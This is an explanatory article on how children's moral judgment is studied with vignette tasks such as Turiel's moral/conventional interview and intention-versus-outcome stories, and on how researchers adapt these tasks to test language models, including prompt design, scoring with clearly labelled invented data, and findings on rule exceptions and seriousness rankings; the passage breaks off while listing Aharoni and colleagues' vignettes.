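# Testing language models with moral tasks designed for children

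## The tasks given to children and what children answer

Developmental psychologists learn how children judge right and wrong mostly by telling them stories. An interviewer reads out a vignette, a short written story about an act, such as one pupil pushing another off a swing. The interviewer then asks whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether the pupil should get into trouble. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget published the best-known early work of this kind in 1932, and psychologists have argued about children's answers ever since.

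Researchers now give such vignettes to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare the replies with those of children and adults. The comparison bears on an old dispute about where moral judgment comes from. Some argue that if a program trained on text, with no social experience, sorts wrongs much as a four-year-old does, children may not need an inborn moral sense to do so either. The usual reply is that the program only imitates what people have written. Evaluating either claim requires knowing what the tasks measure and how firm the findings on children are, because some of those findings depend heavily on the wording of a single question.

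### One kind of rule or two

Piaget, and later the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, held that young children see all rules alike and only later distinguish moral rules from rules about dress or table manners. They believed that preschoolers take right and wrong to be whatever adults decide and enforce. Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages, thought that until about age six, children call an act wrong because it tends to bring punishment, and mean hardly anything else by the word.

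Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he suspected that children distinguish morality from social convention from an early age. To show this, he needed a way to tell whether a child who says "that's wrong" is making a moral judgment or remarking on local custom. He took from R. M. Hare the idea that a moral judgment holds for everyone in similar circumstances, and from Alan Gewirth the idea that an institution's permission does not release anyone from a moral duty. Philosophers had never agreed that these features distinguish moral judgments from other judgments, and Turiel did not try to settle the question. He adopted the features as a hypothesis and based an interview on them.

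### The interview, question by question

The interview now goes by the name of the moral/conventional task. It tests whether a person treats harmful acts differently from breaches of custom.

In the swing example, the interviewer tells the story and asks whether it was wrong to push the other child off. If the child says yes, the interviewer asks whether pushing would be all right if the principal said the school had no rule against it. A child who still calls it wrong shows authority independence, while one who now says it is all right shows authority dependence. Next the interviewer asks whether the push would be wrong at a school in another town or country, or at another time. If the child condemns it there too, the judgment has the feature psychologists call generalizability. Finally the interviewer asks why the act is wrong.

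Turiel and his colleagues call the answers about wrongness, permission and other places or times criterion judgments, because researchers use them to classify the child's view as moral or conventional. The view counts as moral if the child says that pushing is wrong, even with permission and in other places. It counts as conventional if the child says that chewing gum is wrong here but would be fine if the teacher allowed it, and is fine at another school. The child's reasons serve as a check, since Turiel expected children to support a moral judgment by mentioning harm, unfairness or somebody's rights, and a conventional one by mentioning custom, good order, the teacher's orders or the risk of punishment.

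These criteria sort judgments by kind and don't measure whether they are correct. A child who thought eating with the left hand was wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher said, would be classified as making a moral judgment. Criterion judgments and reasons can also fail to match. In 1991 Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked American high school and college students about incest and other issues. Many called incest wrong in every country and regardless of the law, which is the moral pattern, but justified this by citing custom, religion or what is biologically normal, and rarely mentioned harm.

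From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, researchers ran the task repeatedly with clear cases. The moral cases were unprovoked hitting, stealing and wrecking someone's property; the conventional ones were chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling the teacher by her first name. The answers overwhelmingly matched Turiel's predictions. Most children gave the two different patterns of answers by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. Researchers later found the same split in adults, in people of several nationalities and religions, and in autistic children. The task shows at least that four-year-olds do not see all rules alike, and on that point Piaget and Kohlberg were wrong.

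It is less clear why children separate moral wrongs from conventional ones, because the moral wrongs in these studies usually also look more serious. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported at a conference in 2002 that when they matched the two kinds for seriousness, children stopped telling them apart. If that result is sound, part of the distinction children seem to draw between moral and conventional wrongs is a distinction between more and less serious ones.

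Researchers have also used the task to test whether someone has moral understanding at all, but the conflicting results call for caution. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that ten psychopathic offenders answered alike about moral and conventional wrongs, while ten other offenders answered as ordinary adults do. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts. In 2012 Aharoni and colleagues gave a modified, forced-choice version to 109 offenders and found that the total psychopathy score did not predict performance.

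### Shweder, Haidt and the meaning of harm

Turiel also claimed that the acts that draw the moral pattern of answers are those that involve harm, injustice or a breach of rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that this held outside the West. With Mahapatra and Miller, he interviewed orthodox Hindus living around an old temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, and Christians and Jews in a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups thought it was morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. They disagreed about an eldest son who gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong in either case, while the Indians saw serious wrongs and gave answers that fit the moral pattern. The Indian participants treated almost no wrongs as merely conventional.

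Turiel, Killen and Helwig answered in 1987 that the two groups differed over facts. The Hindu participants believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that fish, a "hot" food, might lead the widow to have sex, offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Someone who believes this can condemn the widow's eating fish because of the harm it would do, which is a moral reason in Turiel's theory.

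This is a good reply but hard to test, because a defender can find a hidden harm behind almost any taboo. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt therefore wrote stories about acts that offend but seem to hurt nobody, and asked participants whether anyone was hurt. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken and then cooks it for dinner. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, Or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports how 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Brazil and the United States responded to such stories. Responses differed more by social class than by country. Students at elite universities treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral issues, and their emotional reactions predicted their moral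 judgments better than their beliefs about harm did.

Haidt had shortened the interview, though. He asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, and whether a foreign country where everyone did this would be at fault, but he left out the question about authority. Turiel's school does not accept punishment as a criterion, because people also punish breaches of convention. In studies from 2016 and 2020, Berniūnas and colleagues combined Haidt-style stories with questions much closer to Turiel's. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts that they themselves called harmless.

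Other evidence suggests that harm does matter. The philosopher Shaun Nichols described a dinner guest who spits into his water glass before drinking from it. Participants called this wrong even if the host allowed it, and Nichols attributed their judgment to disgust. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the study in 2009 and asked whether the guest's behaviour affected anyone badly, 71% said that it did, and those participants were more likely to condemn the spitting despite the host's permission. Royzman (2011) summarizes that work as finding that harm in a broad sense predicted who moralized spitting and sibling incest, and negative emotion did not. This contradicts Haidt's finding about emotion fairly directly, but the studies used different acts and different people, and nobody has settled which result generalizes more widely.

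### Adult wrongs

Shweder and Haidt asked whether harmless acts can elicit the moral pattern of answers. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked whether harmful acts always do, a question that had long received little attention. They noticed that the harmful acts in this literature were all schoolyard examples, even in Blair's interviews with imprisoned killers. So they wrote vignettes for adults and collected answers online from 1,635 of them, each of whom saw one pair of scenarios. In one pair, a teacher spanks a disruptive pupil; the law and the principal forbid it in one version and allow it in the other. In another, a sergeant physically abuses commando trainees in mock interrogations, with or against the Pentagon's orders.

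| Act | Said it was OK when authority allowed it | Said it was OK when authority forbade it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

When an act took place also affected judgments. Many participants thought it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004. Judgments of slavery varied much less, with 11% calling it OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South.

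In the right-hand column the teacher or sergeant also disobeys an order, which is itself a fault and could account for part of each gap. The left-hand column, where the act is permitted, is more informative, and its results vary considerably by act. About half of the participants accepted hitting or abusing trainees, but about 85% still condemned abusing prisoners and pulling hair. The order in which people read the two versions also changed the answers in most of the scenarios, and Kelly and his co-authors did not know how to interpret that.

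Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly defended it in *On the Morality of Harm*. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that harm alone is too broad a category. In the experiments in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, people were far more likely to call a harmful act objectively wrong when they saw it as unjust. A participant who thinks a commando has signed up for rough treatment may see that treatment as harmful but not unjust.

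An internet survey is also limited evidence about people in general. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) presented seven vignettes to 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, a Ukrainian village, and urban California. The vignettes described serious wrongs such as rape, wife-beating, theft and bribing a witness. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good, then rated it again supposing that a local authority had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval reliably softened judgments in four societies and showed a weaker tendency to do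 so in the other three. A later study, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, found the same pattern in Los Angeles and Seoul.

Piazza and Sousa drew the opposite conclusion from the same seven-society data. They pointed out that only a minority of participants had softened their judgment at all, and only a minority had gone from calling an act wrong to calling it acceptable. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that their theory predicts weaker condemnation, which doesn't require anyone to stop calling the act wrong, and that the direction of the changes is what matters. Participants who softened their judgment outnumbered those who hardened it by more than four to one when an authority approved, nine to one for acts long ago and eleven to one for acts far away. When the team reduced the scale to bad or not bad, the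 effect remained in six of the seven societies.

Both sides have a point, and the two are compatible. Most people call a rape wrong wherever and whenever it happened, but many also condemn it slightly less when it is remote, which a yes-or-no question will mostly miss. The child data are solid for familiar schoolyard acts, but adults' judgments of adult wrongs vary with the act, the society and the scale, so there is no single human answer to compare other answers with.

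### Accidents and failed attempts

The moral/conventional task leaves out intention, which is most of what adults care about when they blame someone. Another family of vignettes addresses this by separating intention from outcome. In an accidental harm, the agent causes a bad outcome without intending it. In an attempted harm, the agent intends harm but causes none.

Piaget told children stories in pairs and asked which child was naughtier. In his most famous example, one child makes a large ink stain by accident and another makes a tiny one on purpose. Most children under about ten picked the child with the large stain. Piaget concluded that young children judge by results and only later by intentions. Later researchers have repeatedly confirmed a shift of this kind, but they disagree about why it happens and when, sometimes by several years.

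*The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) reports the fullest single set of numbers, from 293 children aged four to eight tested at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt to do harm. In the accident, a boy throws a ball toward the bin where it belongs and breaks a mirror. In the failed attempt, a boy throws the ball at the mirror but misses, and it lands in the bin. After checking that the child had followed the story, the experimenter asked two yes-or-no questions: is he a bad, naughty boy, and should he be punished?

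Children gave more weight to the outcome when deciding on punishment than when judging naughtiness. Counting only each child's first answer, 34% called the accidental harmer naughty, but 53% would punish him. For the failed attempt, 77% said naughty and 56% said punish. Adults show the same pattern when told about two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a hot car. They tend to find the two equally wrong, but would give much more punishment to the one whose baby dies. In the museum sample, the pattern was absent at age four, appeared at five and grew through to eight.

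Cushman and colleagues interpret this as a change in moral thinking itself. If children were only getting better at reading minds or at holding two facts in view, both kinds of answer should shift together. Instead, children begin to excuse accidents when they judge naughtiness, and this later constrains their judgments about punishment. There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The four-year-olds failed the comprehension checks on 28% of their stories, so the task was nearly too hard for them. The order of the stories also had a large effect. On the first story they heard, older children condemned accidents less than younger children did, but condemned failed attempts just as much. On the second, judgments of failed attempts changed with age, while judgments of accidents did not.

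Wording affects children's answers even more than order does. Two much-cited studies, by Zelazo, Helwig and Lau in 1996 and by Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson in 2001, found that children judged almost entirely by outcome. In one story, a boy named Kevin means to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula but gives him a puppy by mistake. The experimenter then asked whether it was okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy. Most children said it was, and so did nearly all the adults. The adults' answers should have raised doubts about the result, because adults don't generally think well of someone who tries to terrify his friend. Both groups were probably answering the literal question of whether it is okay to give someone a puppy.

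*The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, 2016) reran the stories in Britain with 138 children between four and eight and 31 adults. Each participant answered the old question about two of the stories and a new question, "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?", about the other two. With the old question, 96% of the judgments followed the outcome, compared with 26% with the new one. When asked the new question, four- and five-year-olds gave intention and outcome roughly equal weight, and children from five or six onward judged mainly by intention. The experimenters had also removed lines that described the agent as nasty or nice, because these gave away the answer to the new question. If anything, that should have made intentions harder to notice.

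The question about punishment was unchanged, but answers to it were based on intention more often when it came after the reworded question. When a participant wanted to punish a well-meaning agent, or to let an ill-meaning one off, Nobes and colleagues also asked what should happen if the parents found out what the agent had been trying to do. After this follow-up, 72% of the four- and five-year-olds' judgments were based on intention. It seems that many of these children had been predicting what parents do when they can see only a broken mirror.

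A follow-up lowered the apparent age further. In *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt reminded participants of the intention just before asking for a judgment, and in a second experiment also told them that the agent had been careful. In both experiments (75 and 99 participants), even the youngest children judged mainly by intention, though younger participants still gave outcomes more weight than older ones did. This trend with age is real, and it also appeared in the Boston study when children were asked about the agent. But the age at which a child "passes" depends as much on the question as on the child.

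### Custom, accident and mistake

Proft and Rakoczy (2019), in *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, combined the two families of task to find out whether intention matters as much when a person breaks a convention as when they break a moral rule. It might matter less for conventions, because someone who moves the king two squares in chess has made an illegal move whether or not they know the rules, and an onlooker can correct them without blaming them.

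Proft and Rakoczy tested 70 five-year-olds, 70 seven-year-olds and 48 adults in Göttingen with two moral stories and two conventional ones. In one moral story, Grandma's flowers die because somebody gives them the wrong fertilizer. In one conventional story, somebody paints a picture of an elephant green when the rule allows only blue. In every story, one character breaks the rule on purpose. For about half the participants, the other character does it by accident, for example by tripping and knocking the wrong box of fertilizer off the shelf. For the rest, the other character does it unknowingly, for example by pouring from a box that looks right but has the wrong fertilizer inside. Participants rated each character for wrongness, meanness and deserved punishment, and the three ratings were added up. The difference between the two characters' totals shows how much intention affected participants'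 judgments.

At every age, intent mattered more when the norm was moral. Adults made as much allowance for a mistake as for an accident, while children made more for an accident. Five-year-olds did not reliably judge the girl with the mislabelled box differently from the girl who killed the flowers on purpose.

Judging a mistake takes an extra step of reasoning. The child has to work out from what the girl believed what she meant to do, and from that whether she is to blame. Follow-up experiments with other five-year-olds suggest that they can take each step when someone prompts them. When 32 of them were asked only whether the character had done it intentionally, they said yes about half as often for the mistaken girl as for the deliberate one. Proft and Rakoczy conclude that five-year-olds have the necessary concepts but struggle with the number of steps.

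Ochoa, Rodini and Moses found something similar with four- and five-year-olds in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*. In one of their stories, a boy hands over a box that he thinks holds a kitten, but the kitten has been replaced by a skunk. Five-year-olds who understood his false belief gave him credit for meaning well. Four-year-olds who understood it gave him that credit only in a second, simpler version of the task. Neither age group could match rewards and punishments to intentions in such cases, which agrees with the Boston finding that punishment lags behind.

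Nearly all of these children grew up in North America or western Europe, and the adult judgments that children develop toward differ between societies. The review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment in which Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did.

### Accounts of moral development, and how language models learn

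Psychologists and philosophers explain these findings in several ways. Constructivism, the view held by Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel, is that children work out moral concepts by reasoning about their own social experience. In Turiel's version, a child sees that a push hurts, remembers being hurt, compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, and concludes that people ought not to push. Critics object that this leaves a gap between "it hurts" and "people ought not to." According to the social learning account, children adopt moral rules from parents and others around them. Moral nativism is the view that people are born with principles or mechanisms specific to morality. The philosopher Susan Dwyer argues that the moral/conventional split appears so early and so widely that children must start out with something like a universal grammar of morals. Nativists also cite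 experiments in which babies prefer well-meaning characters, and a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument that children know more than their experience could have taught them. Turiel rejects nativism, although his data are among the main evidence cited for it. Mixed positions are common. Nichols thinks that children learn the rules from others but that inborn emotional responses make some rules feel different, while Royzman and his colleagues suggest that an inborn ban on harming people gives certain taught rules their special standing.

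Unlike a child, a language model starts by guessing what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a story about a swing and a question, it continues the page in some plausible way, perhaps with an answer or with more questions. To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on examples of good replies, and then often on human ratings. People compare several answers, and more training makes the kind they preferred more likely. The model is then called instruction-tuned, and is the sort most people meet in a chatbot. Its verdict on hitting may therefore owe something to the original text, the raters' tastes, and the developer's written guidelines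 on how the assistant should behave. The original text may also include the tests themselves, since Turiel's vignettes have been in print since the 1970s, along with much commentary on what children say about them. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training text includes a test or discussions of it.

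## Experiments on moral and conventional transgressions

Nobody seems to have published a study that gives a language model Turiel's whole interview and compares its answers with children's, but researchers have used parts of the interview or similar tasks. Some have asked models how wrong various acts are, others have asked when it is acceptable to break a rule, and one team had GPT-4 explain why ten moral and conventional transgressions were or were not wrong. Turiel's distinction also appears in research on the internal workings of models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used breaches of convention as comparison items when they looked for moral concepts inside 14 models. None of these studies collected the full set of criterion judgments about a single act.

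### Turning the interview into prompts

An interviewer can rephrase a question when a child looks puzzled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel's school also varies the questions to suit the child's age and the aims of the study. A language model receives only a text prompt, so the experimenter has to choose every word beforehand.

A prompt for the swing story might read: "At school, Ben is on the swing. Sam wants a turn, so he pushes Ben off. Was it wrong for Sam to do that, or was it all right?" If the model answers that it was wrong, the next question is: "Suppose the teacher had said that children may push each other off the swing. Would it be wrong then, or all right?" Questions about another country and about reasons follow the same pattern. "The teacher allowed it" and "the school has no rule against it" are different suppositions, because a school may have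 no rule against something that nobody thought to forbid. The permission also has to come from someone other than the victim, because if Ben says that he doesn't mind, the push may just be a game.

The experimenter must also choose an answer format. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models to rate violations from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) and to reply with the number, with any comment on the next line. A scale can also detect the slight softening that Fessler and colleagues measured in adults.

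In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to reply with only "1" or "2". This let them read the probability of each answer directly, which psychologists cannot do with a child. Before a model prints anything, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If "1" and "2" are the only sensible replies, a single query gives the probabilities that repeated runs could only estimate. The drawback is that the model cannot reason before it answers. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all their models, and they had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because it does not give users these probabilities.

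Researchers who cannot read a model's token probabilities have to repeat the question, because a model normally picks each token partly by chance and can give different answers to the same prompt. Kirgis averaged ten separate queries per question for most models. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used three runs and found that verdicts varied most between runs on ambiguous dilemmas. Rewording the story was also most likely to reverse the verdict on these dilemmas.

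Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to separate participants. Twenty runs on one vignette are like twenty interviews with a single child who forgets each interview as soon as it ends. With more runs, researchers can estimate that model's answer to that vignette more precisely, but they need more vignettes and more models to learn whether the answer is typical.

An experimenter can ask the questions about a vignette in one conversation or in separate ones. Within a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its input, so answering "wrong" to the first question can make "wrong" more likely for the second. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) used this effect in *When to Make Exceptions*, where they asked a model a series of preliminary questions about a vignette, fed each question and answer back to it, and only then asked for a verdict. A single conversation is closer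 to Turiel's interview, since children also hear their own earlier answers, but separate conversations prevent the answer to one question from influencing the next. An experimenter could run both, and ask about the other country before the teacher's permission in half of the runs, to see how much the answers depend on format and order. Different vignettes need separate conversations in any case, because an earlier verdict condemning hitting may make the model's verdict on pyjamas more lenient by contrast.

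A model's reasons are harder to code than a child's because chatbots tend to give several, where a four-year-old might say only "because it hurts". In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 explained in a short paragraph why it was wrong to rob a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, mentioning force and intimidation, the victim's right to safety, and the way the robbery keeps an addiction going. A coder could record only the first reason or all of them, and the results might differ a good deal, since a long reply about pyjamas can mention school rules, distracted classmates and respect for others. Either way, two people should code the replies independently and report how often they agree.

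### An invented example

The following figures are made up to show how the scoring works. An experimenter gives a model a vignette about a child who hits a classmate and another about a child who wears pyjamas to school. The experimenter runs each vignette 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Whenever the model calls the act wrong, the experimenter asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

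| Act (invented data) | Called wrong | Still wrong with the teacher's permission | Rate of authority independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a classmate | 20 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
| Wearing pyjamas to school | 14 of 20 runs | 1 of 14 | 0.07 |

The difference between the two rates is 0.88. A model that treated both acts alike would score about 0, and one that always condemned hitting and always excused wearing pyjamas with permission would score 1.

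The second rate has a denominator of 14 because the question about permission makes sense only when the model has already called the act wrong. Dividing by 20 would give 0.05 and would mix up whether the model calls wearing pyjamas wrong with whether a teacher's permission changes that answer. But this denominator can become very small. If the model had called wearing pyjamas wrong in only two runs, the rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and if it had never done so, the rate would be undefined.

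With 1 answer in 14, the usual 95% interval runs from almost 0 to about 0.34, and with 19 in 20 it runs from about 0.75 to almost 1, so the gap is far too wide to be explained by chance variation between runs. This result covers only these two stories. The experimenter would still need to repeat the procedure with stealing, name-calling, chewing gum and calling teachers by their first names, and to compute the same rates for the question about another country. Comparing these rates with children's would require analysing the children's answers in the same way, with the same denominators.

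### Kind of wrong or degree of wrong

A score of 0.88 does not show that the model distinguishes moral rules from conventions, because a much cruder program that makes no such distinction could produce the same score. Suppose that a program gives every act a seriousness score from 0 to 10, subtracts 2 points if a teacher permits the act, whatever the act is, and calls the act wrong if the result is above 2.5. Hitting starts at 8 and falls to 6, so it stays wrong. Wearing pyjamas starts at 3 and falls to 1, so it becomes acceptable. If the seriousness scores vary a little from run to run, the program will produce rates very close to those in the table.

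The same worry applies to the research on children, because of Fitton and Dowker's result with equally serious examples. It also comes partly from the theory itself. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) notes that Turiel's own list of the marks of a moral transgression includes seriousness, along with generality and independence from authority.

The way to catch the crude program is to add mild moral wrongs and serious breaches of convention. The scores below are again invented.

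| Act | Seriousness | Seriousness with permission | Program that tracks only seriousness | Turiel's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a classmate | 8 | 6 | Still wrong | Still wrong |
| Wearing pyjamas to school | 3 | 1 | All right | All right |
| Taking one of a classmate's biscuits | 3 | 1 | All right | Still wrong |
| Wearing a clown costume to a funeral | 7 | 5 | Still wrong | All right |

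The two accounts make opposite predictions about the biscuit and the clown costume but the same predictions about hitting and pyjamas, so only the first two cases can be used to distinguish between them. If a model says that taking the biscuit is still wrong when a teacher permits it, but that wearing the clown costume is fine once the dead man's family has asked for it, then seriousness alone cannot explain its answers.

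Such items take some care to write. An item can say that the teacher allows the theft, but not that the biscuit's owner does, because then it would not be theft. Some respondents may see the costume as cruel to the mourners and therefore morally wrong, which their reasons would show. The seriousness scores should be collected from the model under test, in separate conversations, because it may not give equal ratings to acts that people consider equally bad.

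Ratings can also separate the accounts. If the model rates each act with and without permission, the crude program predicts that permission always lowers the rating by 2 points, while Turiel's theory predicts a large drop for conventional transgressions and hardly any for moral ones. This works as long as the conventional acts are rated high enough without permission to allow a large drop.

### How serious models find different violations

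Many models give breaches of custom very low ratings. Kirgis had 21 models from six companies rate 116 one-sentence vignettes and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans from an earlier survey. Most of the vignettes illustrate one of the separate values on which moral judgment rests, according to Haidt's moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The rest describe people who merely break a social norm. Models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI gave these norm violations an average rating close to 0 on a five-point scale. Only the models from Meta and xAI rated them at least as severely as the Americans had.

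These results suggest that the two kinds of act in Turiel's task are likely to differ greatly in seriousness, so a simple comparison of hitting with wearing pyjamas will have the confound described above. Also, a score of 0 means the act was not rated as wrong, so asking whether permission would make it acceptable tests nothing. The particular vignettes may explain some of this. One of the norm violations is using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one, which few teachers would forbid. Wearing pyjamas to class, or calling the teacher by her first name, might well score higher.

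Kirgis also found that the models ranked the categories of violation roughly as people did, but judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The authority items are about disobedience, such as a girl who takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. Leniency about disobedience doesn't show whether a model would judge a harmful act acceptable if a father permitted it, so the model would have to be asked that directly.

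Wasson and colleagues used some of the same vignettes to test whether models have a stable ranking of violations. They showed five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast) two violations at a time and asked which was morally worse. Each violation illustrated one of seven principles, counting physical and emotional care separately. The researchers grouped the violations into six blocks, from most to least severe according to human ratings. Each block contained all 21 pairs of principles, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

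The team then checked whether the choices were transitive. If a model picks A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it should also pick A as worse than C. Choices that break this rule could not have come from a scale of wrongness. The five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, the choices that the model favoured with a probability of at least one half fitted a single ranking. When the team required a probability of at least nine tenths, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

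Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings that emerged, while violations of authority and loyalty filled the bottom two places in 20. But swapping which vignette came first changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's blocks, physical harm dropped from the worst violation to the second mildest. Averaging over all blocks and orders hid these changes. Four of the five models then put physical harm first and loyalty last, as most people do, but the averaged rankings matched none that the models had produced in any single set.

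The vignettes can't show whether models treat bodily harm as a special kind of wrong, because human raters had scored the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts in every block. A model that responded only to how bad each story sounded would also tend to put physical harm first. In addition, none of the seven principles was about mere breaches of convention.

The instability complicates the idea of a program that tracks only seriousness. Such a program needs a reasonably fixed score for each act, and most of these models did not behave as if they had one for acts of similar severity. A rough sense of seriousness would be enough to separate hitting from wearing pyjamas. Matching a stolen biscuit with an equally serious breach of custom is harder, because two acts that look equally serious when presented in one order may not look so in the other. An experimenter would have to collect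 the ratings in several ways and report them item by item, since an average could conceal the problem.

### Authority and exceptions

No study in this literature directly reproduces the question about permission. The closest is an early paper, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022), which tested a model called Delphi. The Allen Institute for AI had trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations, and it labelled any statement as good, bad or discretionary.

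Fraser and colleagues adapted a questionnaire based on Shweder's division of ethics into autonomy (personal rights and freedoms), community and divinity. Its items are general principles, such as that an action is right if it is socially accepted, or wrong if it opposes religious authority. The team wrote ten prompts for each principle, half about whether such actions are right or wrong and half about whether the consideration matters morally. Delphi's answers gave the most weight to autonomy, then divinity, then community.

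Putting rights ahead of social acceptance is only weak evidence that a model would pass Turiel's test, which is about whether permission changes how a particular act is judged. A person can agree that social acceptance doesn't settle right and wrong and still think that a teacher may allow pyjamas, or even a spanking. Delphi was also trained directly on people's judgments, so its answers reveal little about what a model learns from ordinary text. On a second questionnaire, it agreed with every concrete statement Fraser and colleagues tried, whichever value the statement expressed. They could find differences only by adding mildly opposed versions with words such as "sometimes" and "rarely".

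Jin and colleagues studied when circumstances, rather than a person in charge, make it acceptable to break a rule. They assembled 148 vignettes from studies with American adults, each about one of three rules. The first rule forbids cutting in line, and the second forbids interfering with other people's property. The researchers invented the third, in which a summer camp bans "cannonballing" into the pool, either because the splashes would ruin the children's art or because the noise would distract the children.

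People allowed exceptions to these rules. Only 5% thought that someone whose flight leaves in three hours may skip the line, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first. Only 3% thought that a man called Hank may break all his neighbour's windows for a hundred dollars, while 87% said that he may paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if a stranger would otherwise shoot Hank's son. 70% would let a girl cannonball into the pool to escape a bee.

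Language models from 2022 did badly. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, agreed with the majority of people on 64% of the vignettes, compared with 61% for a program that always answers no. In 98.5% of its mistakes, it upheld a rule that people would have waived. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning the special circumstances. For example, it upheld the ban on cannonballing even on a day when there was no art class to disturb.

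Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before it gave its verdict. Its F1 score, which takes into account both the exceptions it missed and those it wrongly granted, rose from 54 to 64 out of 100. Almost all the improvement came from the vignettes about waiting in line. The score on the property vignettes rose only from 70.0 to 70.7. These figures describe only InstructGPT, which is several generations behind current models.

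The experiment still suggests caution in interpreting authority independence. A model as inflexible as InstructGPT might well say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, as four-year-olds do, but only because it upholds every rule. Only the conventional items would reveal this, because the model would also say that wearing pyjamas is wrong even with permission. Of the three rules, the pool rule is the closest to a convention, since it exists at one camp for one stated reason. Understanding it means seeing that it has no point once that reason is gone. InstructGPT had the most difficulty with purpose. When asked whether an act went against the purpose of a rule, its F1 score was 37, below the 42 for random guessing.

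Single words may also have influenced the model's verdicts. Among the stories about a line for the bathroom, the similarity of two texts correlated with the similarity of their verdicts at 0.90, although across all the vignettes the correlation was only 0.19. In a moral/conventional task, the word "hit" could have the same effect, and an experimenter could check by including a story about a child who hits a ball or a drum.

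*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a newer test of flexibility. The experimenters take a scenario in which someone could break a rule and add the good results of breaking it, a vivid description of the suffering it would relieve, or a close relationship between the people involved. They then measure whether the model becomes more willing to accept the violation. The same design could also test the effect of permission from an authority.

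### Reasons and harmless wrongs

Aharoni and colleagues used the materials closest to those of the moral/conventional task. They chose ten acts from earlier research on the distinction, in which Aharoni had taken part. The five moral transgressions were robbing a man at gunpoint, charging purchases to someone else's credit card, hitting a pizza delivery boy, shooting a dog and setting a fire. The five conventional ones were trying on a shirt in the middle of a shop, wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, a man wearing a skirt to the office, and eating in the boss's office.

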